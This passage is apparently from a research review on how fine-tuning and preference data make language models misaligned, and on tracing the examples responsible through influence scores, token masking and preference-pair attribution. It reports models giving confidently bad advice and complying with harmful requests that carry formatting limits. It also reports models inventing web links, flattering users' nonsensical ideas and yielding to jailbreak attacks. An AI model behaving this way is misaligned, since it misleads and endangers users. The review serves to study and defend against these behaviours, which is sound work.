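The results are very different when the selected examples are the only training data. Paulo and colleagues sorted the career data by influence, divided it into ten bins of 590 examples, and trained a separate set of models on each bin. The most influential bin raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points compared with a random tenth of the data, and the least influential bin lowered it by about 20. The rates in between fell broadly in line with the scores, though not at every step. The examples' effects therefore vary across the whole ranking, not only among a few examples at each end. WildGuard's ranking also produced a gradient, but usually a shallower one.

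Averaging explains much of why the top tenth has such a strong effect on its own while removing the top fifth does so little. Suppose that a dataset's misalignment rate is the average of the rates that its ten bins would each produce alone, and that these rise in even steps from 25% for the least influential bin to 65% for the most influential. The whole dataset then has a rate of 45%. Removing the two most influential bins lowers it to 40.6%, and removing the two least influential raises it to 49.4%.

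The predicted 40.6% is close to the measured 40%. On this arithmetic, the top fifth of the data accounts for 28% of the misbehavior, which is more than its share but leaves 72% for the rest. The prediction for the other end is too low, since the measured rate was almost 55%, so the least influential examples may hold the rate down as well as dilute the others. Real training doesn't simply average the effects of examples, and a random tenth may not give exactly 45%, but the calculation shows that a steep ranking is compatible with a weak filter.

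Smaller subsets follow the same pattern. Of the two 5% selections described earlier, the one with misalignment rates of up to 60% contained the most influential examples, and the one with a rate of about 20% contained the least influential. Adding more examples to a highly ranked 5% lowered the misalignment rate, as expected if the added examples are less influential than those already there. Training on the 5% that WildGuard rated least harmful produced a slightly more misaligned model than training on the 5% ranked least influential, so the classifier was slightly worse than the influence ranking at finding the examples that contribute least to misalignment.

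Models trained on only 1% of the data (59 examples) hardly became misaligned. But one pass through 59 examples in batches of 16 takes only four updates, and the learning rate was set to rise over the first ten, so training ended before it peaked. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the usual number of updates, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset, while the least influential 1% produced almost none.

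So 59 examples can be enough to cause most of the misbehavior, but removing 1,180, including those 59, prevents very little of it. For data like this, it is misleading to call the most influential examples "the examples responsible". They are sufficient to misalign the model but not necessary, because thousands of others can misalign it almost as well.

It is also unclear how specifically the scores measure the *broad* misbehavior. After training on the least influential fifth, models gave bad answers in the training domain slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%. Some examples may have low scores because they do little to teach bad advice of any kind. A filter would still pass the retraining test if it removed the broad misbehavior by making the model learn the narrow task less thoroughly, so it makes sense to measure both the broad misbehavior and how well the model learned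 the narrow task.

Louis Jaburi, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues presented an earlier version of this work, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. According to Epifano, they used bad medical advice and found that removing the most influential examples lowered misalignment about as much as removing those flagged by a safety classifier. Simple gradient dot products also did as well as EK-FAC. In the later experiments, the influence scores outperform the classifier more clearly. These experiments also cover every part of the ranking, whereas the earlier ones, according to Epifano, involved retraining only on the top and bottom.

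### Alternatives to deleting whole examples

Deletion removes training that encourages misbehavior but adds none that discourages it. Epifano compared deletion with correction, in which a language model wrote a sound answer to the same question for each selected example. Both were tested on the same mixture of 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and 6,849 conversations. Epifano selected the examples at random and trained every model for 857 updates.

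| Share of the bad advice treated | Rate after deletion | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice, 3,425 examples, helped less than correcting a tenth of it. Correction also worked better than deletion for a Gemma model and for risky financial advice, where correcting a quarter of the bad examples gave a rate 14.9 points lower than deleting them. Much of the benefit seems to come from having sound advice in the training data rather than from fixing those particular examples. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. Rewording the bad advice without changing its content had no clear effect.

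Correcting examples instead of deleting them changes which ranking is useful, because the example whose deletion has the largest effect isn't necessarily the one that most needs correcting.

Another option is to keep every example and ignore parts of it. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, worked with the same 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice, but without any benign data. They scored each token of each response by how much fine-tuning had raised its log probability:

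score(token) = log p(token) after fine-tuning − log p(token) before

The scores came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was already misaligned. A fresh 1-billion-parameter Llama model was then fine-tuned on the full text, but the highest-scoring 40% of tokens were left out of the loss, so the model read them as context without learning to produce them. Its misalignment rate was 0.4%, compared with 8.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.0% when a random 40% of tokens were left out. With Qwen models, the rates were 0.1%, 4.5% and 6.4%, in the same order.

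If these figures hold up, the signal is spread over nearly all of the examples but concentrated in particular words within them, which would explain why deleting whole examples does so little. But masking may work simply because it removes much of what there was to learn. The tokens whose probability rose most tend to be those to which the original model gave low probability, and the masked Llama model was worse at predicting unseen bad medical advice, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 6.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. Masud and Parvez found that predictions worsened much more for other words than for medical vocabulary, but they trained only one model per condition, and their random mask did not remove the same amount of loss. A fairer control would mask random tokens to which the original model gave equally low probability.

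### Whether there is a place to cut

Filtering reduced measured misalignment to zero in the finance mixture because half of the data was harmless and a judge could identify that half. The career data has no harmless half, so even the best ranking can only make the model more or less misaligned. Paulo and colleagues found that the examples with the lowest EK-FAC scores were harmless in the half-good mixture but not in the career data, so the scoring method doesn't explain the difference.

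A useful first experiment for anyone who doesn't know which sort of dataset they have is therefore to train on a slice from the bottom of the ranking before deciding how much to delete from the top. The examples should be repeated so that the model gets the usual number of updates. If the model stays aligned, the slice can be enlarged until the misalignment rate starts to rise, and that point is a reasonable place to cut. If even the bottom slice misaligns the model, either the ranking is poor or the dataset has no clean part to keep, and someone reading the examples with a good rubric can usually tell which. The approach can also fail on ordinary post-training data, where Rosser and Lee found behaviors that targeted deletion reduced no more than random deletion did.

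## What influential examples have in common

Retraining shows that some pieces of bad advice do more damage than others, but not why. Paulo and colleagues print ten of the career examples that EK-FAC ranked most influential, along with the ten it ranked least influential. In one of the highly ranked examples, a paralegal asks whether courses in the programming language Go would help with a move into software. The assistant replies that Go is useful only for games, and recommends COBOL or a certificate in typewriting. In another, the assistant tells a mobile developer who wants to go into research that the best plan is to wait for an invitation from NASA. In one of the lowest-ranked examples, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course, and the assistant names a free one for beginners. In another, it suggests that a business analyst who wants to move into sales practice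 pitches on friends, which is reasonable advice.

The tone differs too. Six of the ten highly ranked replies contain "only", "solely" or "exclusively", and none of the bottom ten do. Four of the bottom ten contain "might", and none of the highly ranked ones do. But the content overlaps, since replies in both groups tell users to skip formal education.

Twenty examples out of 5,900 can suggest a pattern but can't establish it. *Concept Influence* warns that people who read top-ranked examples disagree with one another, miss patterns and tend to find what they expected.

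### Testing the pattern with a rubric

Paulo and colleagues therefore compared the influence scores with a language model's ratings on the five-part rubric described earlier. The more influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three-quarters of the variation in influence unexplained. Choosing training data by rubric score also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing hypothesis about what makes an example influential. It could be a property the rubric left out, or a combination of the ones it included.

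The result for wrongness is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Scoring may explain some of the difference. Models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which Wang and colleagues class as incoherent and resample. Paulo and colleagues use a single alignment score, so an absurd answer can count as misaligned. Confidence could matter in both cases, because subtly wrong advice can be just as confident as absurd advice.

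### How far models agree

An example's influence depends on the model as well as the text, since different models rank the same examples differently. On the automotive advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Noise explains only part of the disagreement, because scores from different seeds of one model correlate at 0.75 to 0.85. If every model's scores are about equally noisy, dividing a correlation by 0.8 estimates what it would be without noise, which gives roughly 0.4 to 0.75 for the automotive data and leaves the negative correlations negative.

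A correlation doesn't show which model's scores are better, so Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo on data filtered with scores from Qwen and Llama models. These scores were still somewhat informative, but the gap between removing the most influential fifth of the data and removing the least influential fifth was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also generally did best with their own scores. Scores from a model in the same family didn't always work well. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, scores from the 14-billion-parameter version produced only about half the gap that its own scores did.

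A bad-advice dataset filtered for one model may therefore still contain the examples that matter most to another. Anyone who shares such a dataset should keep the original and the deleted examples available so the next user can compute new scores. The problem is smaller when a filter removes nearly all the bad advice from a mixture, as the judge did for Rosser and Lee, because models broadly agree on which examples are harmful.

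One possible reason for the disagreement is that models believe different things. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. With the math data, the misalignment rate rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four domains, the less probability the original model gave the wrong answers, the more misaligned it became after training. The trained model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely but still favored the right ones in multiple-choice questions.

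More incorrect answers could also differ in other ways, so a second experiment kept the false claim fixed. The researchers took 12 facts about recent events and had a model write two sets of training data for a false version of each. They instructed it to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false in the first set, and to describe a world in which the claim was true in the second. The training data did not include these instructions. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first set, misalignment was higher in those that still represented the true fact more strongly after training, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlier about Pluto.

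On this account, models become misaligned by learning to assert what they don't believe. Two models that know different things about careers would then be influenced by different pieces of career advice. Paulo and colleagues did not test this directly. Training loss was a poor predictor of influence in their experiments, but it depends on how unlikely the model finds the wording as well as the claim. A better test would compare the probabilities each model assigns to the bad advice and to a correct alternative.

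### Scoring single tokens

A reply's confidence often depends on a few words, and a score for the whole example doesn't show which ones. TAME, the token-masking method from Masud and Parvez in the last section, instead scores each token by how much fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised its log probability.

The scores come from a publicly available LoRA adapter, which the researchers also applied at partial strength. If θ₀ is the original model's weights and Δθ is the change the adapter makes, the scaled model has weights θ(λ) = θ₀ + λΔθ. Setting λ to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the misaligned one, and the main score compares these two. A run at 0.25 provides a second score as a check on the ranking:

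local score = [log p(token) at λ = 0.25 − log p(token) at λ = 0] / 0.25

This approximates the dot product of Δθ with the gradient of the token's log probability. It resembles the gradient similarity scores described earlier, but it uses the actual change in the weights instead of the query's gradient and needs no backward pass. The two methods' rankings correlate at 0.81. Both rankings reflect what training made more probable, which may differ from what caused the misbehavior, so only retraining can test them.

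The retraining test trained small "student" models on the masked data. Masking the top 40% of tokens reduced the Llama student's misaligned answers from 69 out of 800 to 3. A Qwen student improved about as much, and random masks didn't help either one. These effects are large, but the study is preliminary. Masud and Parvez trained only one student per condition, covered a single domain, used students of at most 1.5 billion parameters and tried no mask smaller than 40%.

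### Words of unwarranted certainty

In the Llama data, words that reassure, play down a risk or generalize, such as "completely", "safe", "unnecessary" and "usually", make up 5.3% of the response tokens but 12.9% of the total score of the top-scoring 1% of tokens. Medical vocabulary makes up 2.9% of the response tokens and only 0.44% of that score. The Qwen figures were similar. Masud and Parvez suggest that misalignment may depend more on stating flawed content with unwarranted certainty than on the content itself.

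Rare words could produce the same pattern. A probability can't rise above 1, so a token's score can't exceed −log p, where p is its probability before fine-tuning. A token that starts at 90% can score at most 0.11, while one that starts at 2% can score up to 3.9. Improbable tokens are therefore bound to fill the top of the ranking, whatever they mean. To control for this, Masud and Parvez split the tokens into five bands by how improbable the original model found them. Within each band, they divided the share of certainty words in the top 1% by their share overall, so a ratio of 1 means no enrichment.

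| Band | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Most predictable fifth | 1.76 | 1.10 |
| Second | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Third | 1.86 | 1.07 |
| Fourth | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| Least predictable fifth | 2.02 | 1.59 |

In Llama, the enrichment of certainty words remains after accounting for rarity, but in Qwen rarity explains most of it. Masking worked in both model families, so certainty words are unlikely to be the whole reason it works.

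The word list is also a rough measure of confidence, because it includes words like "skip", "ignore", "avoid", "not" and "never", which can affect the content of a reply as well as its tone. For example, if a reply tells someone with a serious infection that antibiotics are unnecessary, removing "unnecessary" removes the medical error itself.

Word scores from Llama and Qwen correlated at 0.72, more closely than the example scores from Paulo and colleagues' models, though part of that correlation may only reflect that the same words are improbable under both models. Masks can also carry over between models. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a mask with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and it improved safety in two smaller models that split text into tokens the same way.

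Other evidence points towards overconfidence. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected their fine-tuned models' activations onto eight persona vectors, the three traits that rose most were overconfidence, dishonesty and machiavellianism. Like the rubric result, this is a correlation. A direct test would be to rewrite each piece of bad advice in a hesitant tone, keep the error, and train on the result. Epifano found that rewording bad medical advice had no clear effect, but reworded advice can be just as confident as the original.

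### Whether masking blocks the bad lesson or most of the learning

Perplexity may have risen after masking simply because the student had learned less. To see what the Llama student had missed, Masud and Parvez broke down its perplexity by word type on 200 held-out pieces of bad advice.

| Training | Certainty words | Medical words | Function words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 7.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
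| Random 40% masked | 8.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 11.9 |
| Top 40% masked | 29.4 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 25.1 |

Perplexity on certainty words was 3.7 times as high with the top 40% masked as with the random mask, but perplexity on medical words was only 1.3 times as high. The researchers interpret this to mean that the student didn't learn the overconfident style but still learned most of the medical content.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion. A word like "insulin" may be about as predictable in good advice as in bad, so a student can predict it well without having learned any bad advice. Masud and Parvez report neither the untrained student's perplexity nor whether the masked student gives bad medical advice. The masked student's average alignment score, 93.5, is close to the untrained student's 95.2, as one would expect if training had changed it very little. The untrained student's misalignment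 rate was 0%, so a mask that stops the student from learning anything is no better than skipping the training.

Masking improbable tokens can prevent side effects even when nothing in the data is harmful. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on correct programming solutions, and its performance on other tasks fell by 35% on average. When they masked tokens that the original model gave a probability below about 40%, performance fell by only 0.2%. Masking also reduced the size of the adapter's change to the weights from 17.75 to 0.55. TAME's scores correlate at 0.68 with improbability, so its mask may keep the student close to the original model in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grows as the training loss falls, so learning less could be enough to explain the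 lower rate of misalignment.

However, Wu and colleagues' masked model still improved by about 3% on the programming task, so this kind of mask doesn't necessarily prevent learning. Testing TAME's masked student on medical questions would show whether its mask did.

The score itself could also be more selective. Li, Liu and colleagues train one model on harmful data and another on useful data, and score each token by the difference:

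score = [log p(harmful model) − log p(original)] − [log p(useful model) − log p(original)]

The first bracket has the same form as TAME's score. Masking tokens chosen with only the harmful model improved safety but made the fine-tuned model much less useful. Choosing them with both models improved both safety and usefulness. The tests measured responses to harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to emergent misalignment. The equivalent for TAME would be to subtract the gain in log probability that comes from training on correct medical advice. Words that any medical training makes more probable would then rank lower, and the mask would mainly cover words specific to the bad advice.

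## Tracing unwanted behavior in ordinary post-training data

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers had put the flaw in the training data themselves. Developers of a real assistant face a harder problem, because they combine hundreds of thousands of examples from many sources, nearly all of them well intended, and then discover that the trained model does something nobody wanted. The responsible examples are not labeled, and there may be no small group of them to find. Attempts to trace such behavior have had very uneven results. In one study, deleting 8% of the data removed most of a harmful behavior, while in another, deleting 25% usually worked no better than deleting the same amount at random.

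The two studies looked at different stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses, as in the bad-advice experiments. In preference training, each example has a prompt x and two responses, an accepted one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

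Here p₀ is the probability under the model before this stage, β controls how strongly training keeps the model near that starting point, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the accepted response gains more probability than the rejected one. Features the two responses share, such as their subject, largely cancel in the subtraction, so the model mostly learns the difference between them.

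### A harmful behavior that came from preference training

In the Goodfire study discussed earlier, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri worked with OLMo 2 7B, whose developers have published its preference data and intermediate versions. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor. Afterward, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit. The same thing happened on 120 prompts from a collection of real conversations, each pairing a harmful request with an instruction about length, tone or format. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

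To find the pairs responsible, the researchers computed two kinds of vector, both from the activations a(x, y) of the model before preference training:

behavior difference = a(x, response after preference training) − a(x, response before it)

datapoint difference = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)

They averaged the behavior difference over 150 prompts on which the model had switched from refusing to complying. They then scored each training pair by the cosine similarity between this average and the pair's datapoint difference. As a check, they added the average vector to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly any more without one, so the vector seems to capture this behavior rather than harmfulness in general.

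The scores ranged from 0.59 to −0.63. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted response complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected response refused. The five lowest-scoring pairs had similar requests, but the accepted response refused and the rejected response complied. For example, a poem mocking a public figure's looks scored near the top, while a set of insults for an annoying person scored lowest.

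This probably comes from how the developers built the dataset. For each prompt, they collected answers from several models in a pool of 20 and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the accepted response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected response. This procedure doesn't ensure that a refusal scores higher than a well-formatted harmful answer.

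The researchers then changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Delete every pair with a response from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

Deleting pairs by these scores worked better than deleting them by a gradient method or by a language-model judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses, except at the smallest number of deletions tested, where both alternatives worked better. Scoring also took by far the fewest resources of the three, not counting those needed to find the 150 prompts.

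Swapping has a stronger effect than deleting because it reverses the sign of the datapoint difference. A pair that scored 0.59 scores −0.59 after swapping and trains the model against the behavior, whereas a deleted pair has no effect on training. Swapping slightly reduced math performance, while deletion left math and instruction following about the same. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

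The 84% figure needs more caution. For each source model, the researchers calculated the share of its accepted responses that came from the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, then dropped the four models with the largest shares. If all 20 models had supplied equally many responses, about 37% of the pairs would include at least one of those four, so this cut is probably several times larger than 30,000 pairs. Each way of ranking the pairs also picked out a different set of four models, so there may not be four uniquely bad sources, and 84% is the result for the most effective set. Even so, deleting by source doesn't require an accurate score for every pair, and the model's math performance held up.

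All of this requires someone to have already noticed the behavior. The researchers also tried an approach that doesn't, computing behavior differences for random user prompts and grouping them by their similarity to random training pairs. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the model had begun to comply with. The training pairs for one group taught compliance, while those for the other taught refusal, which the model had evidently failed to learn. The researchers don't claim that this approach would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction.

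### Predicting what preference data will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such changes before any preference training took place. They used Dolci, the preference data for the later OLMo 3 models, with about 260,000 pairs, and a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. They grouped sparse-autoencoder features into clusters, and for each cluster R and each pair they calculated

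u = (features of R active in y⁺ only − features of R active in y⁻ only) / (features in R)

A cluster with a high average u should become more active in the model's answers after training. These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. They accounted for only 58% when made for one kind of prompt at a time, partly because many kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

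Dolci also contains pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, often framed as fiction, and the model was less safe after preference training than before. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same work, targeted changes to the data or the training restored refusals and kept a similar gain in general performance. The model had also started adding invented web links to answers on sensitive topics and praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics, and these problems only partly went away.

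### Where deletion did no better than chance

Rosser and Lee expected similar success with supervised fine-tuning. They started from OLMo 3 7B after "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and trained a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the model's supervised fine-tuning data. They then chose seven behaviors that were more common after this training:

- using bold type and other formatting
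- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Refusal is usually desirable, but it is as good a test of attribution as any other behavior. For each behavior, the researchers ranked the examples with the same kinds of methods they had tried on the risky financial advice, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and asked the new model 100 questions.

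Only refusal clearly responded to targeted removal. For the other behaviors, removing the highest-ranked examples was generally no better than removing random ones, and sometimes worse. One apparent success, on a probe for ethical frameworks, seems to have been an accident, because the retrained model had largely failed to become an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on everything else. Both-sides framing declined as data was removed in steps following a judge's ranking, but it declined just as fast when data was removed at random.

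The most surprising case is the phrase "your feelings are valid", which the retrained models used as much as before, even after a 10% cut. That cut removes 2,500 examples. Only about 300 examples contain the word "feeling", and about 50 (fewer than 0.2%) contain both "valid" and a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so the cut was large enough to remove them all. Rosser and Lee don't say how many of the 50 each method removed. Their judge looked for indirect influences, so it could have given high scores to thousands of other documents. Deleting every match from a plain word search and then retraining would show whether the phrase depends on those examples.

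Another of their experiments suggests that it doesn't, or at least not entirely. When they trained a model only on the coding problems, all the behaviors except refusal appeared, though bold type and the validation of feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture. A model can therefore learn, to some extent, to reassure upset users from programming exercises alone.

Finally, they removed the bold formatting from the training documents and retrained, but the share of answers with bold type didn't fall.

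Training on coding problems alone didn't increase refusal. When Rosser and Lee mixed in the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, the model began to refuse again. Removing these examples weakened refusal, and adding them to unrelated data produced it. Together, the two results are stronger evidence that the examples cause refusal than either would be alone.

### Taught or merely brought out

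Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failures. The training data might teach these behaviors through weak signals spread over nearly every example. Or the mid-trained model might already have the behaviors as part of an assistant persona, which almost any chat or reasoning data will bring out. They favor the second. Mid-training covered 100 billion tokens, including instructions and reasoning, and drew partly on Tulu 3, an open dataset that the developers also used to build the fine-tuning data. Deleting an example from the final stage doesn't undo what the model learned from similar text earlier.

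To test this, they began the mid-trained model's answers with "Okay,", a common opening for its reasoning, and separately looked only at answers a judge considered usable. For several behaviors, this closed the whole gap between the mid-trained and fine-tuned models, which had come from how often the mid-trained model behaved like an assistant at all. A gap remained for refusal, bold type and validating feelings, which were also the three behaviors that appeared least after training on coding problems.

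They then started from an even earlier checkpoint of OLMo 3, from before mid-training, and trained it four times as long so that it could hold a conversation. Filtering now worked somewhat better, especially when they removed 10% of the data to reduce validation of feelings, as one would expect if mid-training had contributed to the problem. The evidence is weak, though, because the models that showed less of a behavior were often worse assistants in general.

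The setup was also small. The fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. If each answer is scored as showing a behavior or not, a rate near 50% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, so the effect of a filter that made a behavior a tenth less frequent could easily go unnoticed. A full training run might also teach the model things that a brief one only brings out.

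One commenter on the post objected to the bold-type result. The commenter believed the researchers had stripped the marks only from the coding data, and in a quick replication, stripping them from the right part of the data did reduce bold type. The commenter also found bold type in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in Rosser and Lee's test, perhaps because the questions were different. The commenter warned that these results could be wrong in subtle ways. Another commenter pointed out that much of OLMo's mid-training data closely resembles its fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee agreed and said they had therefore repeated some experiments without mid-training.

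### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Some unwanted effects of post-training have no visible counterpart in the data. As *Follow the Gradient* recounts, researchers had shown by 2024 that fine-tuning on popular instruction datasets can weaken a model's refusals even though nobody put anything malicious in them. Luxi He and colleagues (2024) then looked for the examples responsible, using the score

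score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g(z) is the gradient of a training example, g_harm is the average gradient of harmful answers to a set of requests, and g_safe is the average gradient of refusals to the same requests. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring benign examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%. A random 100 raised it to only 13%. The selected examples contained nothing harmful, and an unusual number of them were lists, bullet points and math questions.

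This shows that a few harmless-looking examples are enough to do damage, but removing them from a large dataset may not prevent it. *Follow the Gradient* tested removal on all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3. The researchers used SimpleLoRIF, their simplified gradient method, to score each example against 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, then deleted the 20% with the highest scores. They called the remaining data SafeTulu and trained three small models on it, with three seeds each. To measure safety, they used an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when appended to it.

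| Model | Attack success, full Tulu 3 | After a judge's 20% cut | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The paper's reported reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, and for Qwen it amounts to 10.7 percentage points. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, so the seven-point fall for Olmo is less than two standard errors even if all 300 results per dataset are independent. But all three models improved, and a second attack, which spreads the harmful request over several turns, also succeeded least often with SafeTulu. SafeTulu beat random removal and the method of He and colleagues, and it mostly preserved the models' abilities. Using a judge that read the examples barely helped, as one would expect if the harm isn't visible in the text.

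The scores all came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, but they also helped Llama and Olmo. However, Paulo and colleagues found that rankings of bad advice often transfer poorly between models. Perhaps a rough division of a million varied examples transfers better than a fine ranking of 5,900 similar ones.

It is less clear what the deleted examples have in common. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three math collections, while the gradient scores removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%, so the scores reflected a difference between the collections that the judge missed. The deleted examples more often included failed attempts to run Python code, arithmetic told as a story, and simple requests for a function. The researchers guess that very direct answers might reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. One could test this by deleting only the examples with failed code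 and measuring the attacks again.

### Small gains on ordinary chat data

*Concept Influence* includes a test on OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a collection of human-written dialogues of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English dialogues raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers ranked the data by each method and trained only on the examples ranked safest. The vector filter, a simple projection onto an "evil" direction, worked best. Training on its safest 5% matched the full dataset's conversation score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

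Reaching the same ability with a twentieth of the data is useful. The safety gain is harder to interpret, because the evil score rose with the amount of training data, and a model trained on 5% of the data has had less opportunity to change. Only improvements over a random 5% can be attributed to the filter. The scores also span a narrow range, from 0.5 to 2.3 points out of 100, and 5% was the best of many settings.

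*Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026) used its forecaster to filter training data. In each round, the system predicts which failures a dataset is likely to cause, then a classifier checks every row against those predictions and drops the ones that match. The process stops when no predicted failure exceeds the level expected from benign data. The paper tested the filter on 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations that had already passed content moderation. It reports that the filter led to the least misalignment on multiple-choice questions in all four models tested, tied with a plain classifier for one of them. Results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of rows at random, so it is uncertain whether the choice of rows made the difference.

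The researchers also ran an automated audit of GPT-4.1, in which another model holds long conversations with it and looks for bad behavior. Training on the filtered data raised the misalignment score by 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the full data and 0.12 for the plain classifier. The error bars for the filtered and full data overlap, and the improvement appeared only in the longest audits, which ran for 30 turns.

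### What makes a behavior filterable

Tracing can succeed with supervised fine-tuning data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning data denies true facts when a question has a certain form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not invent it. They traced this to about 250 examples that correct false claims in the same form, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Training with fewer of these examples reduced the error, and so did adding examples that confirm true inventions. The model still corrected false claims more than 90% of the time.

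| Behavior | Paired responses? | Where the cause seems to lie | Effect of targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance with formatting instructions, OLMo 2 | Yes | Largely in 8% of the pairs | Down 63% |
| Denying true inventions, Tulu 3 | No | About 250 examples | Lower |
| Refusal, OLMo 3 | No | Examples outside the coding data | Lower |
| Success of jailbreaks, Tulu 3 | No | Unclear, no visible pattern | Down 15% to 22% |
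| Validating feelings, OLMo 3 | No | Partly outside the matching examples | No better than random |
| Both-sides framing, OLMo 3 | No | Mostly in the starting model | No better than random |

Comparing paired responses makes the cause of a behavior easier to find and remove. If accepted responses contain more bold type than rejected ones, that difference pushes the model towards bold type, and a filter can remove it. Bhalla and colleagues left the relevant tokens out of preference training, and formatting mostly returned to its level before that training. This doesn't contradict the failure on OLMo 3, because the model still keeps any formatting it learned earlier. Supervised examples have no second response to show which features matter, and the model may learn their style along with everything else.

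Pairing isn't enough when a trait is diffuse. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately added traits to 5% of their data. Leaving out tokens worked well against a habit of mentioning goblins, which depends on particular words, but less well against cheerfulness or overconfidence. Subtracting a score for the trait from the training reward worked more reliably against those two.

Unwanted behavior is also easier to trace when its cause, and not just its wording, is concentrated in a few examples. A word search could find both the 250 examples about inventions and the 50 or so about valid feelings, and both groups are tiny. Removing examples from the first group changed the model, but removing far more examples than the second group contains did not, probably because other data could bring out the same reassuring manner. Even the invention examples didn't act alone. When Murray and colleagues removed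 the rest of the collection they came from, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, the model became less likely to contradict people in general.

The starting model matters most for the behaviors that no filter removed. The mid-trained model already used both-sides framing once it behaved like an assistant, so removing fine-tuning data could not be expected to eliminate it. Validating feelings is harder to explain, because Rosser and Lee's tests suggest that fine-tuning did teach it, yet filtering still failed.

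Before running attribution, a developer can check whether the behavior arises without the suspected examples. One test is to prompt the starting model to answer like an assistant and see whether the behavior is already present. Another is to train the model once on unrelated data, such as coding problems, and see whether the behavior still appears. If either test produces it at full strength, deleting the examples that look responsible is unlikely to help.

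## Causes that lie outside the flagged examples

Someone could correctly flag every bad-looking example in a fine-tuning dataset and still miss the cause of a behavior. Several of OLMo 3's habits, for instance, survived filtering, probably because the model had them before fine-tuning. A behavior's origin is the training that gave the model the tendency, while its trigger is whatever brings the tendency out, such as a later round of training or a cue in a prompt. Removing the trigger can hide the behavior but leave the tendency in place for something else to bring out.

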